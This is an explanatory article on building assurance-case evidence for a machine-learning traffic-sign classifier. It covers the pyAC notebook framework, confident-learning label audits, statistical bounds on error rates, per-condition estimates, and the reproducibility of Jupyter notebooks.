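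The label audit has the same problem. If 0.2% of the labels were wrong, the number of wrong labels in the test set would equal the number of dangerous errors allowed by the 0.2% limit. Not all of the wrong labels would affect the error count, but their share clearly has to be below 0.2%. How far below depends on the hazard, so the data scientist needs the safety engineer's help to decide whether the audit has found enough of the wrong labels.

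This explanation has the best support of the three, because the people in the study work on ML for critical systems. But only one was a data scientist and only one was an ML model developer, and neither is quoted in the results.

Many data scientists may also never have to write an assurance case, and Jöckel and colleagues give no figures on how many do. The UN's draft rules for self-driving cars call for a case from the manufacturer but don't specify which employee writes it. Obligation does seem to matter, since 12 of Diemert and colleagues' 19 participants named compliance as a reason for preparing a case. One said their team first wrote a case only because a standard required it, and later realised it had value beyond compliance.

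Rismani and colleagues found weak incentives for risk work at companies that develop ML. Participants said management rewards product teams for launches, so risk work can look like a delay. One product manager didn't know whether the research team or the product managers should check that a test dataset was representative. The participants also heard short explanations of two safety-engineering methods. In Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA), engineers list how each part could fail and score the risk. In System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they look for unsafe commands between the parts of a system. The participants thought the methods could give their work useful structure but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

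The participants gave first impressions, since each explanation took about five minutes and nobody tried either method on a project. They also mostly worked at large technology companies and dealt with social and ethical risks. Staff at a car maker that has to produce a safety case have stronger reasons to do this work.

Even there, the data scientist may have little to argue about. Heyn and colleagues report that companies often get around unsuitable standards by making the safety argument about a conventional program that monitors the model. In the sign example, such a program might compare each reading with a map and slow the car when the two differ. The safety engineer could then argue mainly about the map check. One interviewee objected, saying that safety should come from the model and the monitor together.

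### Should safety engineers write the argument instead?

If data scientists have neither the training nor the duty, it may be better not to ask them to use these tools. Safety claims depend on the whole system and its environment. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) extends this point from AMLAS to components that learn by trial and error. The 124 safety practitioners who answered Gleirscher and Nyokabi's survey generally agreed that assured reliability does not imply assured safety. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a detector that recognises a sign correctly but misjudges its location. If the sign applies only to cars leaving the motorway, a car on the main carriageway may brake hard. A test that counts only misread signs would miss this error, but a safety engineer who has analysed the junction would be more likely to think of it.

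The safety engineer could therefore break the argument down until each claim needs only one result, such as the number of wrong labels, and the data scientist could supply that result without opening the diagram. Jöckel and colleagues describe two ways of connecting pyAC to another tool. The first allows for this division of work, because the team breaks down all the claims in the other tool and uses pyAC only to generate the evidence. In the second, data scientists receive a general claim about the component and break it down themselves in notebooks.

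The safety engineer may not know what to ask for. The label audit, for example, has a flaw that is easy to miss, because it checks only images where the classifier disagrees with the label. If somebody labelled a 30 sign as a 60 and the classifier also reads it as a 60, the test counts this dangerous misreading as correct and the audit will usually miss it. The audit can therefore lower the count of 112 but will rarely raise it. A good data scientist would probably notice this and use a second model for the comparison, or check a random sample by hand. A safety engineer who had asked only for a label audit would see a lower count in a report that looked thorough.

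Looking for such flaws can be worthwhile. One of Diemert and colleagues' participants described a team going back over an organisation's safety cases to look for reasons to doubt them. The team found about 25 previously unnoticed problems and could not easily fix about 12 of them. So even if the safety engineer draws the whole diagram, the data scientist should at least read the claim above the audit and have a way to object to it.

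## How does pyAC make notebooks part of an assurance case?

Data scientists have to connect each result to the claim it supports, even if they never open a diagram editor. pyAC is a Python framework for doing this in Jupyter notebooks. Jöckel and colleagues proposed it in an eight-page paper in December 2023, aiming to make creating evidence about ML components more effective and to spare data scientists from learning other assurance-case tools in depth. The eleven authors work at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (Fraunhofer IESE), the companies TRUMPF and NovelSense, and the University of York. One of them, Richard Hawkins of York, also helped develop AMLAS.

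### Claims, measures and blueprints

pyAC represents an assurance case as Python objects of three kinds. A claim has its usual meaning. A measure is something a team can do to support a claim, such as finding and correcting wrong labels. A blueprint gives step-by-step guidance for one way of carrying out a measure. GSN and CAE diagrams have boxes for the claim and for the finished evidence, but none for the work in between.

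The paper's example concerns test data for a traffic-sign classifier. The top claim is that the team's efforts to reduce faults in the data are as effective as is reasonably practicable. This wording comes from ALARP, the safety-engineering principle that the remaining risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The strategy is to argue separately for three properties of good test data: the developers haven't used the data to build the model, the data represent the intended use, and the labels are correct. Jöckel and colleagues develop only the argument about labels in full.

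Every object has an ID, a name and a description. What else it stores depends on its kind:

- **A claim** can hold contexts and assumptions as text, and it lists the measures available to support it. If the author breaks the claim down further, it also stores the strategy and refers to the subclaims. If not, it refers to the evidence and stores a conclusion, which explains whether and how the evidence shows that the claim holds.
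- **A measure** lists the blueprints that implement it. A measure for finding outliers, for example, might have one blueprint that uses a single detection method and another that combines several.
- **A blueprint** refers back to its measure and contains a justification, which explains why this way of working can support the claim.

A blueprint becomes evidence only when somebody applies it to a particular model and dataset. Jöckel and colleagues call the applied version a realised blueprint. It records which versions of the model and data the team used, and it includes its own conclusion about what the result contributes to the claim. Applying a blueprint is like turning an argument pattern into a finished argument, except that a blueprint is a template for doing the work.

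The following sketch illustrates this structure using the label audit with 400 flagged images and 60 wrong labels. It is not pyAC's own code.

```
Claim "test data"
    strategy:     argue over three properties of good test data
    subclaims:    "unseen", "representative", "correct labels"

Claim "correct labels"
    measures:     "find wrong labels"
    evidence:     "label audit, signs v3"
    conclusion:   why the audit is enough to support this claim

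Measure "find wrong labels"
    blueprints:   "label audit"

Blueprint "label audit"
    measure:        "find wrong labels"
    justification:  why this method can find wrong labels
    steps:          run a technique, check flagged images, correct labels

Realised blueprint "label audit, signs v3"
    made from:    "label audit"
    versions:     classifier v3, test images v3
    conclusion:   400 images flagged, 60 labels wrong and corrected
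```

The template's justification needs careful thought. Jöckel and colleagues say it should establish that the blueprint can sufficiently address the claim, but in their example they write only that the method detects potentially wrong labels, which people can then revise, and that this "contributes to the claim". Someone could write that before anyone has seen the dataset. Readers wouldn't learn from it that the label audit usually misses a wrong label when the classifier makes the same mistake.

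The calculations are in separate Python modules called techniques, which aren't tied to any particular assurance case. Techniques follow the estimator interface of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning, in which a method called `fit` learns from the data. A technique can wrap an algorithm from scikit-learn, such as isolation forest, which finds unusual data points, or the team can write its own. A data scientist who knows scikit-learn should therefore find this part of pyAC familiar, and could probably replace one detection algorithm with another by changing a few lines.

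### Inside a notebook

Each claim, measure and blueprint has its own notebook, with a summary section and a management section. Blueprint notebooks also have a section for the work itself.

The summary section loads the stored object and displays its main information. It also lists the notebook versions that the team has exported as HTML or PDF. For claims and blueprints, it shows the most recent conclusion. Jöckel and colleagues intend this section mainly for the assessor, who can start there without reading any code.

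In the management section, the data scientist creates the object, stores it and manages its versions. The references between objects are also useful here. The notebook for a claim displays the available measures, and the notebook for a measure displays the available blueprints, so the data scientist can go from a claim about labels to a method for checking them.

The blueprint section contains the steps that generate the evidence. For the label audit, the steps would be to load the images and the classifier, run the technique, look at the flagged images and correct the wrong labels. The paper's example uses confident learning, a statistical method, to decide which images to flag.

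When the team retrains the classifier, the data scientist can update the version information, rerun the steps and export a new document. The conclusion in the paper's example gives the numbers of suspected and confirmed faults, but Jöckel and colleagues don't say whether pyAC fills them in. If a person types them, the conclusion could still report 400 flagged images after a new run has flagged 380. Somebody would also have to update the claim's separate conclusion.

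Recording the versions does help readers notice when a report describes an outdated test set. Correcting 60 labels creates a new version of the test set, so the sign test report describes the old one. If the sign test also has a blueprint, a reader can compare the versions in the two notebooks and notice the mismatch. Jöckel and colleagues don't describe an automatic check for this, and their blueprints refer to measures but not to one another.

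### Applying pyAC to a component

pyAC is supposed to start as a basic collection of general claims, measures, blueprints and techniques. A team assembles the ones it needs and applies them to its own component. If something is missing, the team adds a notebook, or a Python module in the case of a technique, and the collection grows. pyAC stores objects and documents only when a team applies them to a real use case, so the general templates contain no leftover results.

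Suppose the data scientist has to support the claim that the sign labels are correct. They would open the notebook for that claim, choose a measure from its list and choose a blueprint. After running the blueprint on the sign images, they would write a conclusion and attach the realised blueprint to the claim, with an explanation of why it is enough evidence. If the collection had no blueprint for measuring the amount of rain in the images, they would have to write one, which the next team could reuse.

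Jöckel and colleagues say the framework has three purposes, and this example shows all of them. The lists of measures and blueprints guide the data scientist, running a blueprint generates evidence, and an internal or external assessor can check the stored notebooks. An assessor might also be able to rerun the analysis if they have the same data, model and software.

The guidance is probably the most useful of these. A good blueprint could show how to measure whether the images cover the expected weather, while an argument pattern may include only the requirement that they do. But pyAC can provide this guidance only for claims that already have blueprints, and the paper demonstrates just one. The people who write the claim and its conclusion must still decide what share of wrong labels is acceptable given the hazard.

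### Joining the safety engineer's tool

pyAC covers only the ML component, so its results have to reach the assurance case for the whole car. Jöckel and colleagues propose two arrangements, which divide control of the argument differently.

The safety engineer can use the system-level tool to break down all the claims. The data scientist then uses pyAC to generate evidence for each lowest-level claim and sends it back. The safety engineer controls the whole argument, and the data scientist decides only how to produce the results.

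The main danger is that a data scientist may receive a claim without its context. For instance, the restriction to public roads in Germany may be several levels above the claim about labels. A data scientist who receives only the bottom claim could audit images from all over Europe and report a lower share of wrong labels than the German images have. pyAC has fields for contexts and assumptions, but Jöckel and colleagues don't explain how to fill these from the other tool.

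Doubts recorded in the notebook may also fail to reach the safety engineer. If the evidence box in the diagram contains only a link to the exported notebook, the engineer has to open the document and read the conclusion to see a warning that the audit misses certain errors.

**Refining a general claim in pyAC.** The safety engineer can give the data scientist one high-level claim about the quality of the component. The data scientist breaks it down in notebooks, generates evidence for every subclaim and returns the accumulated evidence. The data scientist therefore controls everything below that claim. This would suit a safety engineer who doesn't know which checks an ML component needs, but it requires a data scientist who can write an argument.

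The reasoning may not come back. Jöckel and colleagues say that the evidence goes to the external tool, but they don't say whether the subclaims, strategies and assumptions go with it. If they don't, the diagram for the car has a single claim about the classifier with only documents underneath. One of the notebooks might assume that the car never leaves Germany, while the fleet records show that some cars do. The safety engineer has the records and the data scientist made the assumption, so both might miss the conflict.

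The choice between the arrangements depends partly on the other tool. AMLAS already breaks down the argument about the component, so returning evidence for its finished claims seems to suit it best. In the AMLAS Tool, the user could enter the file path of an exported notebook for the data validation results. Jöckel and colleagues also suggest safeTbox, a tool for the safety of the overall system, and mention a planned extension of a common exchange format to cover evidence about ML. They leave integration with both tools to future work.

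### What the example leaves open

Jöckel and colleagues show that Python objects can represent the parts of an assurance case and that a label check can be attached to a claim. They didn't test pyAC on data scientists outside the team, measure how much time it saves or compare it with another tool. They call the approach "promising", which is fair for a short concept paper, but their statement that it removes the need to learn other tools in depth is still a prediction.

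The example is also small. Jöckel and colleagues divide the life of a dataset into several phases, and the label check belongs to data analysis, in which a team looks for faults and corrects them. In the next phase, data testing, the team estimates how many faults remain so that the test result can allow for them. The claim about misread speed limits depends most on these remaining faults. The published diagram of the example has blanks for the numbers of suspected and confirmed faults.

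Its claims are also rather easy to satisfy. The claim about labels is that the effects of incorrect data "are considered". A team could truthfully say this whether it found 60 wrong labels or 6,000. In the diagram, the conclusion for this claim is identical to the realised blueprint's. It states that some labels were suspect, some of those were wrong, and people revised them. A claim's conclusion should explain why the team's work was enough, but this one only records what the team did. If the framework's developers left out this explanation in their own illustration, beginners may well do the same.

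The number of notebooks could also become a burden. The branch about labels alone needs four: two for claims, one for the measure and one for the blueprint. With a claim, a measure and a blueprint for each of the other two properties, the total would be ten, and that would cover only one phase of the work on the test data. In GSN, the same argument would have four claims, one strategy and three pieces of evidence, which fit easily on a page. A team with dozens of notebooks would probably want a view of the whole tree, but Jöckel and colleagues don't describe one in pyAC.

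### Developments since 2023

pyAC doesn't appear to have been released publicly. The preprint by Jöckel and colleagues contains no link to the code, and web searches turn up no package, though a repository under another name would be easy to miss. There also seems to be no follow-up paper or published account of industrial use. Three of the eleven authors work at TRUMPF, but the paper includes no report of the company using pyAC on a product.

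The planned link between pyAC and AMLAS had not been added to the AMLAS Tool by November 2025. It may have been built in pyAC instead, but nothing published suggests this.

Four research projects helped to fund the work on pyAC, including DAITA, which Lisa Jöckel led at Fraunhofer IESE. DAITA ran from March 2021 to October 2022, according to *Software Campus Abschlussbericht der Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft* (Nouak, 2026), the final report on a German programme that trains future IT leaders through small research projects. Fraunhofer IESE says the project developed a framework for evaluating and improving test data. pyAC probably grew out of DAITA, since the two share a lead researcher and an interest in test data. Nouak lists two publications from DAITA, the paper on a common testing vocabulary and the one by Kläs and colleagues on quantitative evidence. The list omits the pyAC paper, so any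 later work could also be missing from it.

A team that wanted to try pyAC today would therefore have to ask the developers for the code or write its own version. The three classes are simple, so a competent Python programmer could probably reproduce them in a few days. The tested blueprints would take much longer, because each needs somebody who understands both the method and the claim it is meant to support.

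## What does producing one piece of evidence involve?

Jöckel and colleagues demonstrate pyAC with a label check. In the traffic-sign case, this check has to support the claim that the test labels are correct enough for the team to show that the classifier reads a speed limit as too high, without a warning, in fewer than 0.2% of images. A test set with 1% wrong labels is a poor basis for a claim about a 0.2% error rate, though it may be fine for choosing between two models.

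The test data must be correctly labelled, unseen during development and representative of the intended use. Jöckel and colleagues derive these three qualities from the statistical idea of a random sample, in which the images are independent of one another and come from the same distribution as those the car will encounter.

Separate folders for training and test images don't guarantee that the test images are unseen. If both folders contain frames from the same drive, the classifier has already been trained on nearly the same pictures, so keeping each drive entirely in one folder is safer. To be representative, the images also need to show conditions in the proportions found on the intended roads. If 3% of driving there happens in heavy rain, about 3% of the images should show it. Kläs and colleagues treat each quality as a claim that needs its own evidence, but they develop only the claim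 about labels, which they consider among the most pressing problems in practice.

### Finding the suspicious labels

Rechecking 100,000 labels by hand takes a long time, so a data scientist would usually start with the labels most likely to be wrong. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, find these by comparing the labels with a model's predicted probabilities. The probabilities must be out-of-sample, meaning the model hasn't trained on the image, because a model can memorise a wrong label and then predict it. The sign classifier has never trained on the test images, so its probabilities qualify. If it had, the data scientist could split the images into, say, four parts, train a model on three, use it to predict labels for the fourth, and repeat until every image has a prediction.

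Here is an invented example with nine images and three speed limits.

| Image | Label | Probability of 30 | Probability of 60 | Probability of 80 | Counted under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 30 |
| C | 30 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.02 | **60** |
| D | 60 | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 60 |
| E | 60 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | none |
| F | 60 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.47 | **80** |
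| G | 80 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 80 |
| H | 80 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 80 |
| I | 80 | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.15 | **60** |

Each class has a threshold, which is the average probability of that class among the images that carry its label. For 30, this is (0.96 + 0.90 + 0.03) / 3 = 0.63. The thresholds for 60 and 80 are 0.61 and 0.45. The method assigns each image to the most probable class among those whose probability reaches their threshold.

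Image C is labelled 30, but only its probability for class 60 reaches the threshold, so it counts as a 60. Image F is labelled 60, and the classifier also gives 60 the highest probability. But that probability, 0.51, is below the threshold for 60, while its 0.47 for class 80 reaches the threshold for 80, so F counts as an 80. Image E reaches no threshold and is not counted. Each class has its own threshold because a model can be more confident about some classes than others, and a single cut-off would then flag too many images in one class and too few in another.

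The counts form a square table, with the given label down the side and the estimated class across the top.

| Label | Counted as 30 | Counted as 60 | Counted as 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The label and the estimate agree for images on the diagonal. A person checks the three images off the diagonal, C, F and I. Suppose the person finds that C and I both show a 60, so their labels are wrong, and that F shows a dirty 60 and has the right label.

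Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. One condition is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, not on the individual image. This is doubtful for road signs, since people are more likely to mislabel a 30 sign in fog than in sunshine.

### Why flagged labels don't give an error rate

In the best-known use of confident learning on test data, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) ran the method on ten public test sets. They asked five online workers about each flagged example, except in the two largest sets, where they checked a random sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the estimated share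 of wrong labels was at least 3.3%. That share ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to about 10% for QuickDraw, a set of quick sketches.

The true error rate may be well above the minimum found by flagging. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the flags gave an error rate of about 6%. Experts then reviewed one random unflagged image from each class and found problems with 16% of the labels. Since about 89% of the test images were unflagged, this raised the estimate to around 20%, with most of the problems among the unflagged images.

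Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives 11.1% for the same images using a new relabelling and 15.7% using an older one. Much of the difference from 20% seems to come from photographs that show several objects. The experts in 2021 counted a label as a problem if another label fitted equally well, whereas Guo counts it as correct. Without those cases, the 2021 figures come to roughly 9%. A team that checks sign labels needs a similar rule for cases such as a photograph that shows one speed limit for the motorway and another for the exit. The team may not be able to write the whole rule in advance. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), who relabelled ImageNet's validation images, argue in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* that people discover some errors and problems of definition only while labelling.

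When a component has to find signs in a whole street scene, its test data can have a different problem, missing labels. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) finds that most label errors in four common object-detection test sets, two of them filmed from cars, are objects nobody marked. Checking the existing labels one by one can't find a sign that has no label.

In the label audit of the sign classifier, 60 of the 400 flagged images had wrong labels. The label error rate of the whole test set is therefore at least 0.06% (60 of 100,000 images), and it could be higher because nobody looked at the other 99,600. The 15% error rate among the flagged images doesn't apply to the whole test set, because the check picked those images for looking wrong.

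Guo's results show that the number of wrong labels a review finds depends heavily on which photographs are selected. Of the photographs that all 66 of his standard classifiers get wrong, 61% have a wrong label, compared with 28% of those that a single classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong. ResNet-50 gets about a quarter of the photographs wrong, so reviewing all of those would uncover wrong labels on about 7% of the whole set. In total, 11.1% of the set has wrong labels, so the review would miss more than a third of them because ResNet-50 agrees with the label on those photographs.

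Those are the labels that can hide a dangerous misreading, so auditing only the disputed labels biases the result in the classifier's favour. For example, if image D in the table above were a 30 that graffiti had made look like a 60, confident learning would leave it on the diagonal.

Classifiers learn labellers' mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 ImageNet models on the mislabelled photographs whose labels the workers had been able to correct. When the team switched from the original labels to the corrected ones, the large model NASNet fell from 1st to 29th and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to 1st. ResNet-50 rose from 20th to 2nd, partly because the team had used a ResNet-50 to choose which labels to question. A team that audits its test set with its own classifier gives that classifier the same advantage.

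### What random samples can show

To estimate how many labels are wrong, someone has to recheck a random sample of images, including those that nobody suspects. The reviewers should see neither the old label nor the classifier's prediction. In the 2021 study, both the online workers and the experts saw the model's suggestion. The workers spent five seconds on each flagged image and accepted the suggestion for 25% of them. The experts spent about 67 seconds on each image and accepted it for 18%, often finding that neither label fitted.

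Suppose the team runs a pilot test on 3,000 random images, and the classifier's reading matches the label on all of them. Its error rate could still be above zero. If the true rate of disagreement is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 3,000 images is (1 − *p*)<sup>3000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.10%, so 0.10% is the 95% upper bound. Any higher rate would have produced at least one disagreement more than 95% of the time. When a test finds no disagreements, 3 divided by the number of images approximates this bound.

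The team then rechecks the labels of 300 of these images, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. The same calculation gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.99% on the share of wrong labels.

Kläs and colleagues show how to combine the two numbers. If the classifier misreads a sign, either its reading differs from the label and the test counts an error, or the label is wrong too and hides it. There can't be more hidden errors than wrong labels, so

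*p*<sub>true</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>measured</sub> + *p*<sub>label</sub>

The true error rate is therefore at most 0.10% + 0.99%, or about 1.1%. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. This sum is the worst case, in which every wrong label hides an error.

Almost all of the 1.1% comes from the labels. With 30,000 test images and still no disagreements, the total would fall only to about 1.0%. The classifier matched the label on all 300 rechecked images, and those labels were right, so it read all 300 signs correctly. That alone gives a bound of 0.99% with 95% confidence, so the other 2,700 images in the pilot test do not tighten the bound. The sum becomes useful when the large test contains some errors, because a large sample measures their rate much more precisely than 300 images can.

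The full test is in this situation, with 106 dangerous misreadings in 100,000 images after the audit. At the required confidence of 99.99%, the upper bound on the measured rate is about 0.15%, which leaves 0.05% for wrong labels. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, twice that share of the labels (0.1%) are wrong, and the classifier must make fewer than 64 errors instead of fewer than 149, so a classifier with 106 would fail.

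To show with 95% confidence that no more than 0.05% of the labels are wrong, the team would have to recheck about 6,000 random images and find no mistakes. For 99.99% confidence, it would have to recheck about 18,400. At 67 seconds each, 6,000 images would take one person about 112 hours, though a speed-limit sign should be quicker to check than a photograph that could belong to any of 1,000 classes.

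The team can make this a little easier by counting only the labels that are higher than the real limit, because only those can hide a dangerous misreading. If a 60 sign is labelled 30, any reading above 60 is also above 30, so the test still counts it. A few labels that are too low would therefore do no harm to this claim, though they could make the classifier look worse than it is.

### What the notebook should record

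For the pilot test, the conclusion in the notebook could read as follows.

> These results apply to classifier v3 and the pilot test set of 3,000 images from public roads in Germany. Two people relabelled 300 randomly chosen images without seeing the old labels or the classifier's readings. They found no wrong labels, so with 95% confidence at most 0.99% of the labels are wrong. The classifier's reading matched the label on all 3,000 images. Together, the two checks support a true error rate of at most 1.1%, with at least 90% confidence, but not the required limit of 0.2%. We assume that the images are independent and representative of these roads, that nobody used them in development, and that the two people read every sign correctly. We don't know how reliable the labels are in fog, because only three of the 300 relabelled images show it. Testing more images will not help much until we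 recheck more labels.

This is less pleasant to write than "suspect labels were reviewed and corrected", but it shows the safety engineer that the claim isn't yet supported and what would help. It also lists what could make the numbers wrong. For example, if the 3,000 images were 30 frames each of 100 signs, they would be far from independent, and the real bound would be much higher than 0.10%.

The assumption about the two people also needs evidence. The ImageNet experts initially agreed on only 77% of the photographs and settled the rest together. Guo had one person label a sample from a different set of difficult photographs and estimated that 41% of the labels were wrong, or 57% after correcting for errors that person had missed. Speed limits are much easier to label, but if the reviewers overlooked half of the wrong labels, the bound of 0.99% would double to about 2%. The team could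 measure the share they overlook by adding some deliberately wrong labels to the old set and counting how many the reviewers' new labels expose.

### Two reasons to accept a risk

The audit and the random recheck both concern wrong labels, but they belong in different parts of the assurance case. Kläs and colleagues split the argument about an ML component into two branches, each with its own criterion for acceptable risk.

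One branch has a fixed target, such as the 0.2%. The target for the whole system might come from the principle that a new technology must not add noticeably to the existing risk of death, or from the expectation that automated cars should cause fewer crashes than human drivers. Safety engineers then work out what that target requires of the component. The evidence comes from the specification, testing and measures during operation. Training the model well is necessary to meet the target but doesn't prove that the model meets it.

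In the other branch, the team uses ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") to argue that it has taken every precaution worth its cost. Work on the training data and the model also counts as a precaution.

A component that meets only one of the two criteria may not be good enough. The best classifier that anyone can build at a reasonable cost might still misread 0.5% of signs, which would satisfy ALARP but miss the target. When the target is easy, a team could meet it without making the cheap improvements that ALARP requires. Kläs and colleagues mention a warning system for a minor risk, where even a warning that often fails is better than none.

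The confident-learning audit supports the ALARP branch, because correcting the wrong labels made the test result more reliable. A useful record would include the number of wrong labels found and the effort it took to find them. If people found 60 mistakes in the 400 most suspicious images and only one in the next 400, the team would have a reason to stop looking.

The random recheck serves the target branch, because it limits how many wrong labels remain. ALARP can't replace it, because an argument based only on reasonable effort assumes that such effort makes the remaining label errors too rare to matter. Kläs and colleagues say that, in their experience and that of practitioners they have spoken to, achieving this would usually take far more than reasonable effort. In their example, they assume that 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and they suggest estimating the figure from repeated labelling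 or from how often several labellers agree. A real case would need an upper bound like the one above, since an estimate of 0.1% from a small sample could easily be too low.

### When one error rate isn't enough

Even a sound overall rate is an average, so it can hide a much higher rate in some conditions. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 test images show fog, and 50 of the 106 dangerous misreadings occur in those images. The overall rate of dangerous misreadings is 0.11%, but in fog it is 5%.

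In *CUBICS*, for example, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) divide the conditions in which a component will operate into situations, such as a rainy night, and keep a separate estimate for each. They tested a detector on BDD100K, a public set of driving images, and counted how many of the people in the images it found.

| Situation | People found | People in the images | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
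| All conditions together | 16,101 | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 22 | 25.0% |

The estimates start from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so the figure for fog is 6/24 instead of 5/22. This makes almost no difference with thousands of observations, but it prevents absurd conclusions with very few. For instance, the images contained only one truck on a foggy night, and the detector missed it. The raw detection rate would be 0%, while the CUBICS estimate is 33% with very high uncertainty.

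The overall figure of 65.3% is a poor guide to performance in fog, although it looks precise because it is based on so many people. It is hard to say how poor from only 22 people in fog. A conventional 95% interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, all well below 65%, but even that interval is too narrow if several of the 22 were in the same few images. Herd and colleagues conclude that a result like this would justify either collecting more data in fog or not using the system there.

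CUBICS can also combine the situations into one figure, weighted by how often each occurs. For people, this gives the same 65.3% as simple pooling, but about 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes doubt about the rare situations and about how rare they are.

The method also needs each image to be labelled correctly for weather and light. When Herd and colleagues deliberately moved results from clear days into the fog category, the estimate for fog improved. Even a few misplaced results visibly changed it because there were so few genuine fog results. If the system is unsure about the weather, CUBICS can split a result between situations, for example 80% to rain and 20% to dry, but it can't correct a wrong label assigned with high confidence.

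The number of situations also grows quickly as a team adds conditions, and many situations will have hardly any data. Within each situation, CUBICS assumes a constant failure rate and gives every miss the same weight, although missing a person right in front of the car is worse than missing one far away.

For the sign classifier, the safety engineer has to decide whether 0.2% is a limit for all driving combined or for each kind of weather. If fog needs its own limit, it also needs its own label check. A random sample of 300 images would include about three in fog, and if all three labels were correct, the team could conclude only that fewer than 63% of the fog labels are wrong. The team would have to draw a separate random sample of fog images, in which both the classifier and the labellers find signs hardest to read.

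## Can an assessor trust a notebook as evidence?

A conclusion such as "the classifier's reading matched the label on all 3,000 images" is only useful to an assessor if the code in the notebook produced that number. Jupyter doesn't guarantee this. A notebook is divided into cells, and the data scientist can run the code cells in any order, as often as they like. These cells share one memory, which keeps every variable until someone restarts the kernel, the program that runs the code. A cell's result can therefore depend on anything that ran before it, including code that someone has since edited or deleted.

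### Three cells, two error rates

Suppose the car discards the blurriest 5% of camera frames before the classifier sees them. To match this, the data scientist loads the results for the 100,000 test images, drops the blurriest 5% and calculates the rate of dangerous misreadings. The numbers in brackets show the order in which the cells ran.

```
[1]  results = pd.read_csv("sign_test_v3.csv")
[2]  results = results[results.blur < results.blur.quantile(0.95)]
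[3]  results.dangerous.mean()
```

In this invented example, the filter leaves 95,000 images with 80 dangerous misreadings, a rate of 0.084%. Suppose the data scientist adds a comment to the second cell and runs it again before running the third. The filter then drops the blurriest 5% of the remaining images, leaving 90,250. Blurry signs are harder to read, so dangerous misreadings fall to 60 and the reported rate to 0.066%. The classifier hasn't improved, and the code still contains a single filter. The only trace of the extra run is that the numbers in brackets are now 1, 3 and 4.

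In *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues call this a hidden state and describe two other ways to get one. If the data scientist deletes the filter cell after running it, the notebook reports a filtered rate without showing the filter. If they change 0.95 to 0.99 without rerunning the cell, the notebook shows a filter that nobody applied, and the numbers in brackets stay in order. A gap in those numbers is also weak evidence of a hidden state, because rerunning a cell to redraw a chart leaves one too.

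### How often does this happen?

In the same study, published in 2019, Pimentel and colleagues tried to rerun 863,878 Python notebooks from GitHub. Only 24% ran to the end without an error, and only 4% gave the same results as before. About 29% stopped because a library was missing, and 13% because of a problem with a file. Another 15% stopped at an undefined variable. Hidden state can cause that error, but it wasn't the main reason notebooks failed.

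These figures are now mainly of historical interest, since the notebooks came from repositories created between 2013 and April 2018. The team also tested reproducibility strictly. It compared results character by character, so even a new date in the output counted as a difference, and it ran cells only in the order of their bracketed numbers. In *Understanding and improving the quality and reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks*, Pimentel, Murta and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that this may have made the notebooks look less reproducible than they were. According to *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), trying other cell orders raised the reproducibility rate from 4.90% to 15.04%.

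In *FlowBook*, Freund, Berger and colleagues (2026) looked directly for problems like the double filter. They examined 61 notebooks from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and flagged 203 cells that might give different results when someone reruns part of the notebook. For at least 126 of these cells, a partial rerun changed a visible output. This shows how easily the problem can arise, but not how many saved outputs were wrong.

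Running cells in the wrong order sometimes causes a crash. For *Why do Machine Learning Notebooks Crash?*, Wang, Meijer and colleagues (2024) collected 64,031 ML notebooks with 92,542 crashes and worked out the causes of 746 crashes by hand. They attributed 19.4% of the 746 to the way notebooks work. About two thirds of those, or 13% of the 746, came from running cells out of order, and the rest from carrying on after an earlier cell had failed. The team selected only notebooks that contained a crash, so these percentages don't show how many notebooks crash. For an assessor, a crash is less worrying than the double filter, because the data scientist will notice a crash, while the double filter produces a plausible number and no warning.

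People can guard against silent errors with assertions, which are lines of code that stop the program if a condition is false. *Characterizing Feedback Statements in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2026) compares assertions with lines that only display a value at the end of a cell, using 195,575 notebooks from GitHub and Kaggle that use a major ML library. The researchers extracted 1.09 million statements, of which about 8% were assertions. In a sample of 816 statements that they classified by hand, assertions made up 31% of those from GitHub and 1% of those from Kaggle.

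*Understanding Feedback Mechanisms in Machine Learning Jupyter Notebooks* (Shome, Cruz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, also counted print statements. It found them in about 180,000 notebooks, while only about 25,000 contained an assertion. It gives the second figure as 8.5%, which is a share of all the notebooks collected. The share of the 195,575 ML notebooks would be about 13%.

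In the GitHub sample, assertions were most common during model building. People mostly read evaluation results by eye, although much of the evidence for an assurance case comes from evaluation. Some of the displayed lines are really checks. One compares the number of rows before and after a change to the data and displays True or False, but the later cells still run if it displays False.

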